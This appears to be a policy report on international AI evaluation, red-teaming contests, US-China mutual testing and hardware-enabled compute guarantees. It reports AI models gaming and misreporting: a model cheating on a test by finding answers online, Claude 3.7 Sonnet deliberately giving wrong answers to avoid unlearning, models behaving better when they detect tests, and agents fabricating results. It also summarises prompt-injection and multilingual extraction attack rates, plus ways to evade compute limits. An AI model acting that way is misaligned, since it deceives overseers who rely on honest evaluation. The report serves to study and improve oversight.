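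Seah and colleagues list among their key findings that Model F declined and Model E was largely unaffected, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. But the detailed analysis supports a decline in Model E, so an evaluator who read only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

Some puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Both models failed every attempt at another puzzle, probably because the test machine could not download a file that an ordinary web browser could. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. Most of the affected puzzles could still be solved another way, but the scores may have understated what the models could do.

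### After the third exercise

Singapore and South Korea later ran a smaller joint test. A summary published with Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) describes 12 office and customer-service tasks, which agents sometimes completed correctly while mishandling sensitive data. Checking only the finished work would have missed this.

The Network as a whole (abbreviated NAAIMES under its new name) turned to writing guidance. In July 2026 its members completed their first best-practice document, for outside evaluators who test AI for businesses and governments (NAAIMES, 2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose benchmarks, settings and scoring rules, how to elicit a model's capabilities, and which logs to keep. The members plan to write more guidance,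 particularly on evaluating agents.

This is useful groundwork, and much of it follows directly from the problems in the three exercises, but it does not commit any member to accept another's results.

### Red-teaming contests

The Network's exercises mostly used fixed lists of questions and tasks. Even the jailbreaking prompts in the multilingual exercise came from an existing collection, so they could not change in response to a model's defences, as a human attacker's prompts can. Governments have worked with human attackers mainly through public contests.

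Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran one on AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants repeatedly got every model to engage in every kind of forbidden behaviour. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attacks in a large contest succeeded 1.5 to 6.7 percent of the time, depending on the model. A model's size and general ability had little connection with how secure it was.

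The American and British institutes and several AI companies then worked together on data from a later Gray Swan contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They planted instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a website, and succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least resistant.

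Even when these percentages are low, they matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. At 8.5 percent, it would take about eight. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A government that tested only weak models would therefore learn little about resistant ones. A collection of attacks on the most resistant models could also be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. CAISI expected to receive the participants' attack strategies and use them to improve its own tests. It did not report any fixes by the companies whose models had failed.

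### Singapore's challenge

Singapore has brought together a wider group of countries for red teaming than the Network has. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held a first challenge in November 2024. According to IMDA (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries, including China, looked for biased stereotypes in AI models.

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a second challenge in January 2026. Institutes in 14 countries nominated more than 80 experts from fields such as AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics. After a technical training session, the experts tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated AI applications. The Chinese team came from Concordia AI. The United States did not field a team, although representatives of the Network attended as observers.

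Each team had three hours in total to attack the same seven applications in English and in one language from its region. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting differences between languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Exploiting how the model breaks up text | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Appealing to authority, manners or culture | 37.56% | 26.26% |
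| Disguising the request as a legitimate task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concluded that the applications were generally more vulnerable in regional languages, but the evidence is mixed. The difference was very large for one type of attack, moderate for another and close to zero for disguised tasks, while appeals to authority or culture worked better in English. The same people also attacked the same applications in both languages, so practice in one could have helped them in the other.

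One generic question extracted the secret on the first attempt in Khmer but took 58 attempts in English. Vietnamese participants quickly found prompts that worked in their own language, but had less success when they tried them on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Each language seems to need its own tests, and an English-speaking government would struggle to run them alone.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. IMDA gave each country one of two underlying models, depending on which languages the models officially supported. If attackers did better in Thai than in Korean, the cause might have been the language, the model or the skill of the team.

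IMDA recommended measures including filters on the applications' output, separate safety training for each language, and repeated tests of the same prompt, but it did not report that anyone had adopted them. Because the applications were built for the contest, it matters more whether developers of real products follow the advice, which a follow-up test could check.

### Relying on another country's test

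Before one government can rely on another's result, the two need to agree on considerably more than the name of the benchmark. The exercises suggest at least these terms:

1. The exact model version, with its temperature, length limits and tools.
2. How much effort the testers will put into elicitation, and who writes the prompts.
3. How many attempts the model gets, and whether one success is enough.
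4. Which country's laws and customs apply to a translated question.
5. What counts as a pass, and how many automated grades humans will check without seeing the judge's verdict.
6. How the testers will confirm that each task works, and which logs they will keep.

The number of attempts can reverse a result. In the cyberattack tests on Intercode, one model had a mix of successes and failures on 49 percent of the puzzles, and the other model did on 57 percent. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has about a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. For a dangerous capability, the chance over ten attempts is probably more relevant, because a criminal can also try ten times.

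The same choices would give a dishonest government room to cheat. A government that wanted its model to look harmless could use plain instructions or a short length limit and call them reasonable. The differences so far arose between partners who wanted to agree, yet the British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 still differed by more than nine points when the two used different prompting strategies. The pilot's organisers discussed registering the experimental plan in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would make such manipulation harder. A stricter rule would let the other side's experts do their own elicitation.

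Sharing the evidence is harder still. The pilot teams found the cause of their disagreement only because they could read each other's code and transcripts, which were safe to share because they contained school mathematics. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. But the Canadian institute would withhold sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. If two governments disagreed about whether a model could help to make a pathogen, the transcript that could resolve their disagreement might contain instructions for making one.

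## Could rival states red-team each other's models?

Rivals have more reason than allies to withhold the transcripts behind a test result and to distrust a result that comes without them. They could still test each other's models in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the model's owner has to reveal.

### Forms of testing

| Form | What a state exposes | Among allies or within one country | Between the United States and China |
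|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Its questions, software and techniques | Yes, in the International Network | Partly, because institutes publish some of their tools |
| Running the same test separately and comparing results | Scores, and logs if the other side wants to check them | Yes, in the International Network | No official example |
| Testing openly released models | Nothing that isn't already public | Yes | American and British institutes test Chinese models |
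| Testing closed models in a sealed facility | The model's answers, but not its weights | In demonstrations | No |
| Placing outside evaluators in laboratories | Training methods, internal records and staff | Yes, at Anthropic since October 2026 | No |

The American and Chinese statements of November 2026 were about sharing test practices, the least intrusive of these forms. Singapore's red-teaming challenge included a Chinese team but no American one.

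The best-documented testing between rivals uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* explains that Chinese developers increasingly promote such models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private. American and British officials can therefore test many leading Chinese models without China's permission.

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 CAISI judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July, also covered safeguards. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models and would help develop cyberattacks, but it appeared harder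 to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

Later that month CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the two main tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. The other simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

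| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block any of this work. One success in ten is a rough measurement, since a model with a true success rate of 1 percent or 40 percent could plausibly produce it. No one was defending the simulated network, either. Even so, the result gives officials some idea of what a criminal could do with a model that anyone can download.

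China gets much less from these tests. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the comparison did not name the American models, so a Chinese institute could not repeat it. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which a Chinese institute cannot do. Such testing is closer to surveillance than to cooperation, and it is possible only while Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights.

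### The risks of working together

To go beyond testing public models, rivals have to deal with each other directly. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of cooperation against the four risks they identify: research on verification methods, shared protocols (written procedures and standards), shared infrastructure (computers and software for safety research) and evaluation.

Joint safety work can advance capabilities because some safety techniques also make models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Whichever state is ahead has the most reason to worry that joint work will help its rival more than itself.

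Cooperation can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, researchers might need to know the grid's weak points.

| Risk | Verification research | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities for all | Unlikely, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Very low if they record existing knowledge | Possible, because developers can reuse the tools | Unlikely directly, but a hard test can become a target |
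| Helps the rival more | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Minimal | Possible, but shared access makes misuse easier to notice | Serious for techniques that draw out dangerous abilities |
| Exposes secrets | Possible, through details of chips and data-centre security | Low if they avoid sensitive topics | Possible if it builds on national systems | High for cyberattack, low for bias or false statements |
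| Gives openings for sabotage | A backdoor could let a state fake compliance | No direct access, though states may bend standards to their advantage | Partners could tamper with systems or misuse computers | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests on live systems |

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research and protocols as easier to cooperate on because neither requires much new knowledge about how to build AI. For example, a method for confirming how much compute a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance roughly what the other could see. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, and the two sides can agree on them without access to each other's systems.

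Sharing infrastructure is harder because it has so many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a harmful model. Evaluation gives a partner close access to the models, and its techniques can be valuable. Evaluators found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some reasoning models. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill could also use a reliable test of that skill to measure progress.

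These ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. They also seem to vary at least as much within each area as between areas. A jointly designed verification device with a hidden backdoor could do far more harm than a joint test of whether models make false statements. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. For evaluations, they suggest choosing subjects that do not involve secrets.

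*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, is more cautious, recommending that the United States talk to Chinese experts now but consider avoiding technical cooperation. The safer topics it suggests are risk-management frameworks, the thresholds at which a model becomes a serious concern, and incident reporting. The United States might even learn from China about reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required it in some form.

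RAND's main argument is that safety research often has a second use. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks could help train that skill. Research into models' inner workings aims to provide assurance, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips. Safer AI could also encourage riskier behaviour. American officials once withheld nuclear locks from Pakistan because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead it to keep them at higher readiness.

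RAND partly accepts that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. CAISI's later estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro supports this argument, since a technique that saved Chinese developers four months would halve the gap.

However, this argument applies only to techniques that China does not already have. The British institute's evaluation software, Inspect, is public, so refusing to discuss it with Chinese researchers would keep nothing from them. RAND and Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols but disagree mainly about verification research and tests on harmless subjects. Bucknall and colleagues are more convincing about these tests, because a test can be technical without containing anything worth stealing.

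### Whether the tested model is the deployed model

Suppose China reported that one of its closed models had refused every request for help with a cyberattack. American officials would want to know whether the public gets the same model that was tested, whether the testers ran the tests they described, and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

Bucknall and colleagues list verifiable audits, whose reported results an outsider can confirm, as a possible area for joint research. If the model is open-weight, both sides can easily check that they have the same one by comparing fingerprints of the files they downloaded.

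A developer with a closed model could give the testers a cautious version and release a different one. To prevent this, the developer could publish a fingerprint of the model's weights before the test, and a sealed facility could confirm that the tested weights match it. After release, a verifier could pick some of the model's answers to customers at random and have the facility recompute them with the same weights. Answers from another model would usually fail to match. The developer would have to keep records and allow checks for as long as the model was in use, which is much more intrusive than a single test.

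A deployed system combines a model's weights with standing instructions, filters and software tools, and a change to any of these can alter its behaviour. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the American systems had their safeguards deliberately turned off, unlike the public versions. This made sense for measuring capability, but the scores do not show what an ordinary customer could get the systems to do. An audit would therefore need to fingerprint the whole system, and the two governments would have to agree on which updates require a new test.

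Such an audit would still cover only models that the developer has declared.

### Whether the testers did what they reported

In August 2026 an American start-up, Frontier Security, announced that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the isolated environment where a model runs during a test. The model had found the test's answers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. Wired and Reuters reported the story the same day.

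According to AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?*, Frontier Security had built the sandbox from a British government template that included GitHub in a sample list of permitted websites. The template came with a warning against allowing internet access. Two days after its announcement, the company acknowledged that it had left GitHub on the list. The model had cheated on the test but had not escaped the sandbox.

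A verifiable audit could have exposed this mistake sooner, but it would not have prevented it. The testers would commit to their settings, questions and scoring rules before starting, then keep complete logs. The other side could inspect the settings, rerun a random sample of the answers and regrade them. This would have confirmed that the test ran with the recorded settings, but someone would still have had to notice that one of those settings let the model reach GitHub.

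Committing in advance also makes selective reporting harder. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, and a government tests it with 100 requests. If the government secretly runs five such tests and publishes only the best, the published refusal rate will average about 93 percent. All the logs behind that figure would be genuine. If the government had committed beforehand to a single registered test, the other four would break the rules, but the rival would need some record of the model's use to discover them.

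Audits cannot easily show that testers tried hard enough, because a report that a model resisted every attack can be accurate even if the attacks were weak.

### Whether the model behaved differently because of the test

Some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this Anthropic model, released in September 2025, showed such awareness about 13 percent of the time, much more often than earlier models. For example, it might tell the tester that it suspected a test.

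Anthropic's researchers then suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to fake or suspicious situations. The model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic did not think the model was trying to fool anyone, but could not rule out that it rarely deceived in tests partly because it recognised them.

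Models can also hide their abilities. In March 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test and let it discover that a high score would lead to "unlearning", the removal of some of its knowledge. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* reports that 33 percent of the time in one version, the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning. In one case it deliberately gave several wrong answers before deciding to answer correctly.

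Verifiable audits are of little use when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, since its misleading answers still come from the right model under the stated conditions. A government could also train this behaviour deliberately, by teaching a model to refuse requests that resemble its rival's known tests. Testers could make that harder by keeping their questions secret until the developer has committed to a fixed set of weights. Secrecy would not help if the model recognised tests in general, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did.

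More promising checks compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use, or examine its internal activity, as Anthropic did. A rival state can examine an open-weight model's internal activity on its own computers, but it would need deep access to the developer's systems to do the same with a closed model.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every leading AI company admit a team of independent evaluators with continuing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

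In the next two steps of Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

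Anthropic has since begun hosting outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Evaluators from other organisations get less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

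METR's evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason. Experts have questioned how independent evaluators can be when the companies choose them. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The arrangement is new and still voluntary, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making embedded evaluators part of American law.

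China has not proposed embedded evaluators, although its officials describe many of the same dangers. On 14 September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the national internet regulator.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) raises several concerns about AI models, nearly all of which an American evaluator could share. These include models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The framework cites industry reports of models that deliberately performed worse after detecting a test, and of others that broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores. It also notes that outsiders struggle to audit the safeguards of closed models,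 and that developers of open models cannot repair every copy.

The two approaches differ in who gets access and when.

| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | China's binding rules on generative AI | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Outside organisations that Anthropic chooses | Regulators | Developers, during training |
| When | Throughout development | Mainly around and after public release, with powers to inspect training data and algorithms | Throughout development and use |
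| Legal force | Voluntary | Law | Guidance |

China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that companies' duties under Chinese rules generally begin when they offer an AI service to the public. Regulators can review afterwards how a company trained its model, but no independent evaluator has a right to be in the laboratory during training. The rules are also weaker when a company only publishes a model's weights, since this may not count as providing a service. A dangerous model used only internally might also receive little outside scrutiny before release.

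Chinese regulators have legal powers that METR lacks, but what they learn may not reach anyone abroad. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their safety tests. The United States has no comprehensive federal disclosure rule either, so China depends on what American companies choose to publish.

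Neither system was designed to reassure a rival. China would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit selected by an American company, and the United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese regulator's private findings. The two countries could address this more directly by exchanging evaluators, but Anthropic withholds its models' design even from METR, so it would be very unlikely to show more to Chinese officials. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable to both governments, though they could also leak commercial secrets.

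The competition over chips makes an exchange even less likely. Amodei combines his proposal with continued restrictions on chip exports to China, and TC260 lists such controls among the risks to AI safety. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* adds that an appendix to the Chinese framework includes respect for national sovereignty among its principles for trustworthy AI, which China could readily cite to refuse foreign evaluators. China's foreign ministry has called for stronger global governance led by the United Nations, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports, without proposing a way for outsiders to inspect laboratories.

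### A first exercise

Rivals could begin by testing whether agents built on open-weight models admit when they have failed, which would involve no military or commercial secrets. Concealed failure is a problem on both sides. The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* describes a Reuters review that found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents showed behaviour such as deception or self-replication. Many of the agents used Chinese models. Some had concealed a failed task by simulating results and fabricating files, and one American researcher said US laboratories were seeing the same warning signs.

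CAISI could take part for the United States. RAND noted in 2025 that China had no official national counterpart, but that several Chinese institutions did similar work. The exercise might run as follows:

1. Each side nominates one open-weight model from its own country. Both record the fingerprints of the files.
2. Each side writes 50 office tasks that an agent cannot complete, such as summarising a report that does not exist. They exchange fingerprints of the tasks first, so that neither can change its tasks after seeing the other's.
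3. They agree on the software, the settings and the number of attempts, and on what counts as a fabricated result.
4. They exchange the tasks. Each side runs all 100 on both models, using its own isolated computers.
5. They release their scores at the same moment and then exchange all their logs.

Suppose the American team finds that the Chinese model fabricated results in 30 of the 100 tasks, while the Chinese team counts 14. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time. Each side might at first suspect the other of cheating.

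The teams might find a more ordinary cause in the logs. Perhaps in 12 of the American team's 30 cases, the agent invented a figure but labelled it an estimate. The American graders counted this as fabrication, but the Chinese graders would have accepted it. If both sides agree to accept labelled estimates, the American count falls to 18, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap of four. The two teams could then rerun some of each other's tasks to confirm that the logs are genuine.

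A second round could check for test-aware behaviour by adding a line to each task saying that it is part of an evaluation. If fabrications fell from 18 to 6, both sides would know that the model behaves better when told it is being tested. If the number stayed the same, they would learn less, because the model might have recognised the original tasks as tests too.

The United States would learn how a Chinese institute grades a Chinese model, and whether the institute reports faults that American testers can also see. China would learn the same about the American institute and would get the logs and settings it lacked in the Kimi K3 test. Both would get a set of tasks that their developers could use to make agents more honest.

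That last benefit also poses the risk RAND describes, on a small scale, since companies will trust honest agents with more important work. The other risks are low because the weights are already public, the tasks contain no secrets, and isolated computers limit the damage if a partner hides malicious code in a file. The two sides would still learn nothing about each other's closed models. To test those, they would need a sealed facility or evaluators in the laboratory.

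## Which technical safeguards could rivals build or share?

Rival states could also build safeguards together. Some would be as simple as a common form for reporting accidents. The most ambitious is a device, fitted to every advanced AI chip, that could prove to other countries what the chip had done and stop it from breaking agreed limits.

### A device that holds chips to agreed limits

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this device a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. They propose it because no inspector or international body has the trust of all the major powers, and they hope a machine everyone can examine could fill that role.

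The device has two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre and reads the data and instructions that pass between them. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips so that the owner cannot tamper with them.

Suppose two states have agreed that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The device could enforce the limit as follows:

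1. A factory that both sides supervise seals the AI chip and the guarantee processor into the enclosure. The processor holds a private key for signing statements.
2. When the AI chip starts up, the processor sets its count of operations to zero.
3. As the chip trains a model, the processor counts the operations. Whenever the chip sends results to another chip, its processor attaches the count so far, and the receiving processor adds this to its own records.
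4. If the total reaches the limit, the processor blocks further work. In a milder version, it only reports the total.
5. When training ends, the processor signs a certificate that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP. The certificate reveals neither the exact figure nor the model's design.
6. Every three months or so, the processor must receive an update or a new licence, or it stops the chip.

Counting operations is complicated because chips pass results back and forth. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each processor kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Each processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that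 contributed, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, these records would take only about 30 megabytes.

A developer might also stop training just below the limit, export the partly trained model and re-import it as new data so that the count restarts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor has checked the data's origin or the data is at least three months old. They estimate that a developer using this trick would then need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

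The states would publish the device's source code but keep separate signing keys, so nobody would hold a master key. Before accepting a new rule, the processor would check that enough of the agreed parties had signed it, for example four out of five. A small adjustment, such as moving the limit within an agreed range, might need fewer signatures than a complete rewrite.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that someone has opened it, and seals and cameras may be enough for this. It would not stop a state that had decided to break the agreement openly, because the state could cut the seals and carry on. A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a fine electrical mesh in its walls. If a drill cut the mesh, the device would erase its keys and could destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge.

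Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Engineers could replace the cards in existing servers without redesigning the AI chips. Encrypting the network card's traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of an H100's, compared with 11 percent for encrypting all the traffic between the chip and its memory.

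### What exists and what remains unsolved

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. But the only prototype their April 2025 report mentions uses detailed measurements of a chip's power consumption, which is far from counting operations across a cluster.

Nvidia already sells some of the necessary functions under the name Confidential Computing. Its chips can encrypt the data they work on and sign a statement of what software they are running. The version available in early 2025 worked only within a single server. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in 2026, extends the encryption to all 72 AI chips in a rack and the links between them.

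This is useful progress, but it does not help a government that distrusts Nvidia. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) found that the proprietary parts and undocumented functions of Nvidia's system make it hard for outside researchers to study. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates this kind of technology as needing research before governments could rely on it to verify AI work. Attackers may be able to work out a chip's secrets from its timing or power use, and if someone breaks its built-in cryptography, the owner has to replace the hardware.

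The enclosure has similar problems. Petrie and Aarne counted four commercial devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American certification for cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. An AI chip also gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls without giving an attacker a way in.

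An attacker with enough time can photograph a chip's structure and extract its secrets, according to a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference. A government that owns the data centre has plenty of time between inspections.

Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining work into four projects.

| Project | Main problem to solve | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Allow cooling and repairs without giving cover to tampering | 2–10 person-years |
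| Guarantee processor | Make an open design that outsiders can check and that is fast enough to recheck some of the AI chip's work | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of computations | Describe what thousands of chips did together and confirm each step | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic rule checks | Determine from that record whether the work obeyed the rules | 14 or more person-years |

The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10–100 million. At $40,000 a chip, the chips and servers in the 32,000-chip example would cost about $1.3 billion, more than ten times the upper figure. They think deployment could take two to four years if the device fits easily into existing servers. If chipmakers have to build it into new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replace the old ones in frontier AI development.

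Repairs may be the hardest part to fit into existing practice. The 32,000-chip site is expected to have about 15 interruptions a day. Software causes some of them, but technicians would have to open an enclosure to fix others, and a state could use those repairs to hide tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in each enclosure so that it can stay shut after a few failures.

The guarantee processor also needs a way to verify the data it reads. A network card can request the contents of a chip's memory, but the request passes through other components, and a skilled attacker could make one of them return false data. Petrie and Aarne list this as an open question.

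### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Even if engineers solved these problems, a government might not trust a safeguard its rival had built. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator claimed that tracking and remote shutdown technology gave the chip a backdoor vulnerability, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

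Nvidia denied the claim. A spokesperson quoted in CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* said the company's chips have no backdoors that give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

The CAC offered little evidence. Its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Neither would show that the H20 contained these technologies. The CAC may also have had commercial motives, since doubts about an American chip help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. The United States had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier.

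But China had reason to be suspicious even without finding a backdoor. American politicians were openly asking for location checks. Nvidia's denial that its chips contained hidden functions may well have been true, but Chinese officials had no good way to confirm it because the design was secret.

This is a problem for the route to FlexHEG that Petrie and colleagues outlined three months earlier. They expected American export controls to create demand for early versions. The rules they suggested included compulsory location checks and a mechanism that could disable chips if an untrusted country seized them. Such rules might speed up the engineering, but they would also give China good reason to see the device as an American weapon, even if the designers later published the source code.

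### Designing a device that both sides can trust

Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to make a device acceptable to both sides. The quickest is to let foreign experts examine an existing design, but some flaws are very hard to find this way. People have long suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that outsiders were free to study.

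The two sides could instead design the device together from the start. Engineers would have to justify every choice to colleagues from the other side, which would make it easier to notice any that served no legitimate purpose. Aarne and Petrie think this may be necessary for the enclosure, because physical defences have no equivalent to the mathematical proofs that can verify some properties of software.

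If the two sides cannot work together that closely, they could instead use two guarantee processors, one from each side, that must agree. They would also need to protect the part that compares the results, perhaps by putting one side's enclosure inside the other's. This duplication might raise the cost of the safeguards from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong.

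The states would then have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing observers from each bloc in the factories, distributing the finished devices at random, and testing about one in every 1,000 in detail. If a state slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the testers would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). If it altered all 32,000 devices for the site in the earlier example, they would almost certainly pick some.

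A state that only wanted to smuggle out a powerful model might need just one altered device, and the chance that testers would pick it is 0.1 percent. They could also pick it without recognising the alteration, because some hardware flaws are nearly impossible to see. Using two processors from different suppliers is more convincing protection than sampling alone, because a hidden flaw in one would not let a state cheat if their outputs still had to agree.

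### Standards for protecting model weights

A standard for protecting model weights would require much less joint engineering. Both governments have an interest in keeping criminals and terrorists from stealing a powerful model, whichever country developed it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts existing security rules from NIST and keeps model weights in protected areas called weight enclaves. AI chips in an enclave prove their identity to one another before exchanging data. They can also prove to an outside party that they are running approved software before that party sends them anything sensitive.

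Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly develop such protocols, as well as ways for an inspector without access to a laboratory's weights to confirm that they are protected. Countries already share international standards for cryptographic equipment while building their own versions. A joint standard for protecting weights would be public, and each developer would keep its own keys.

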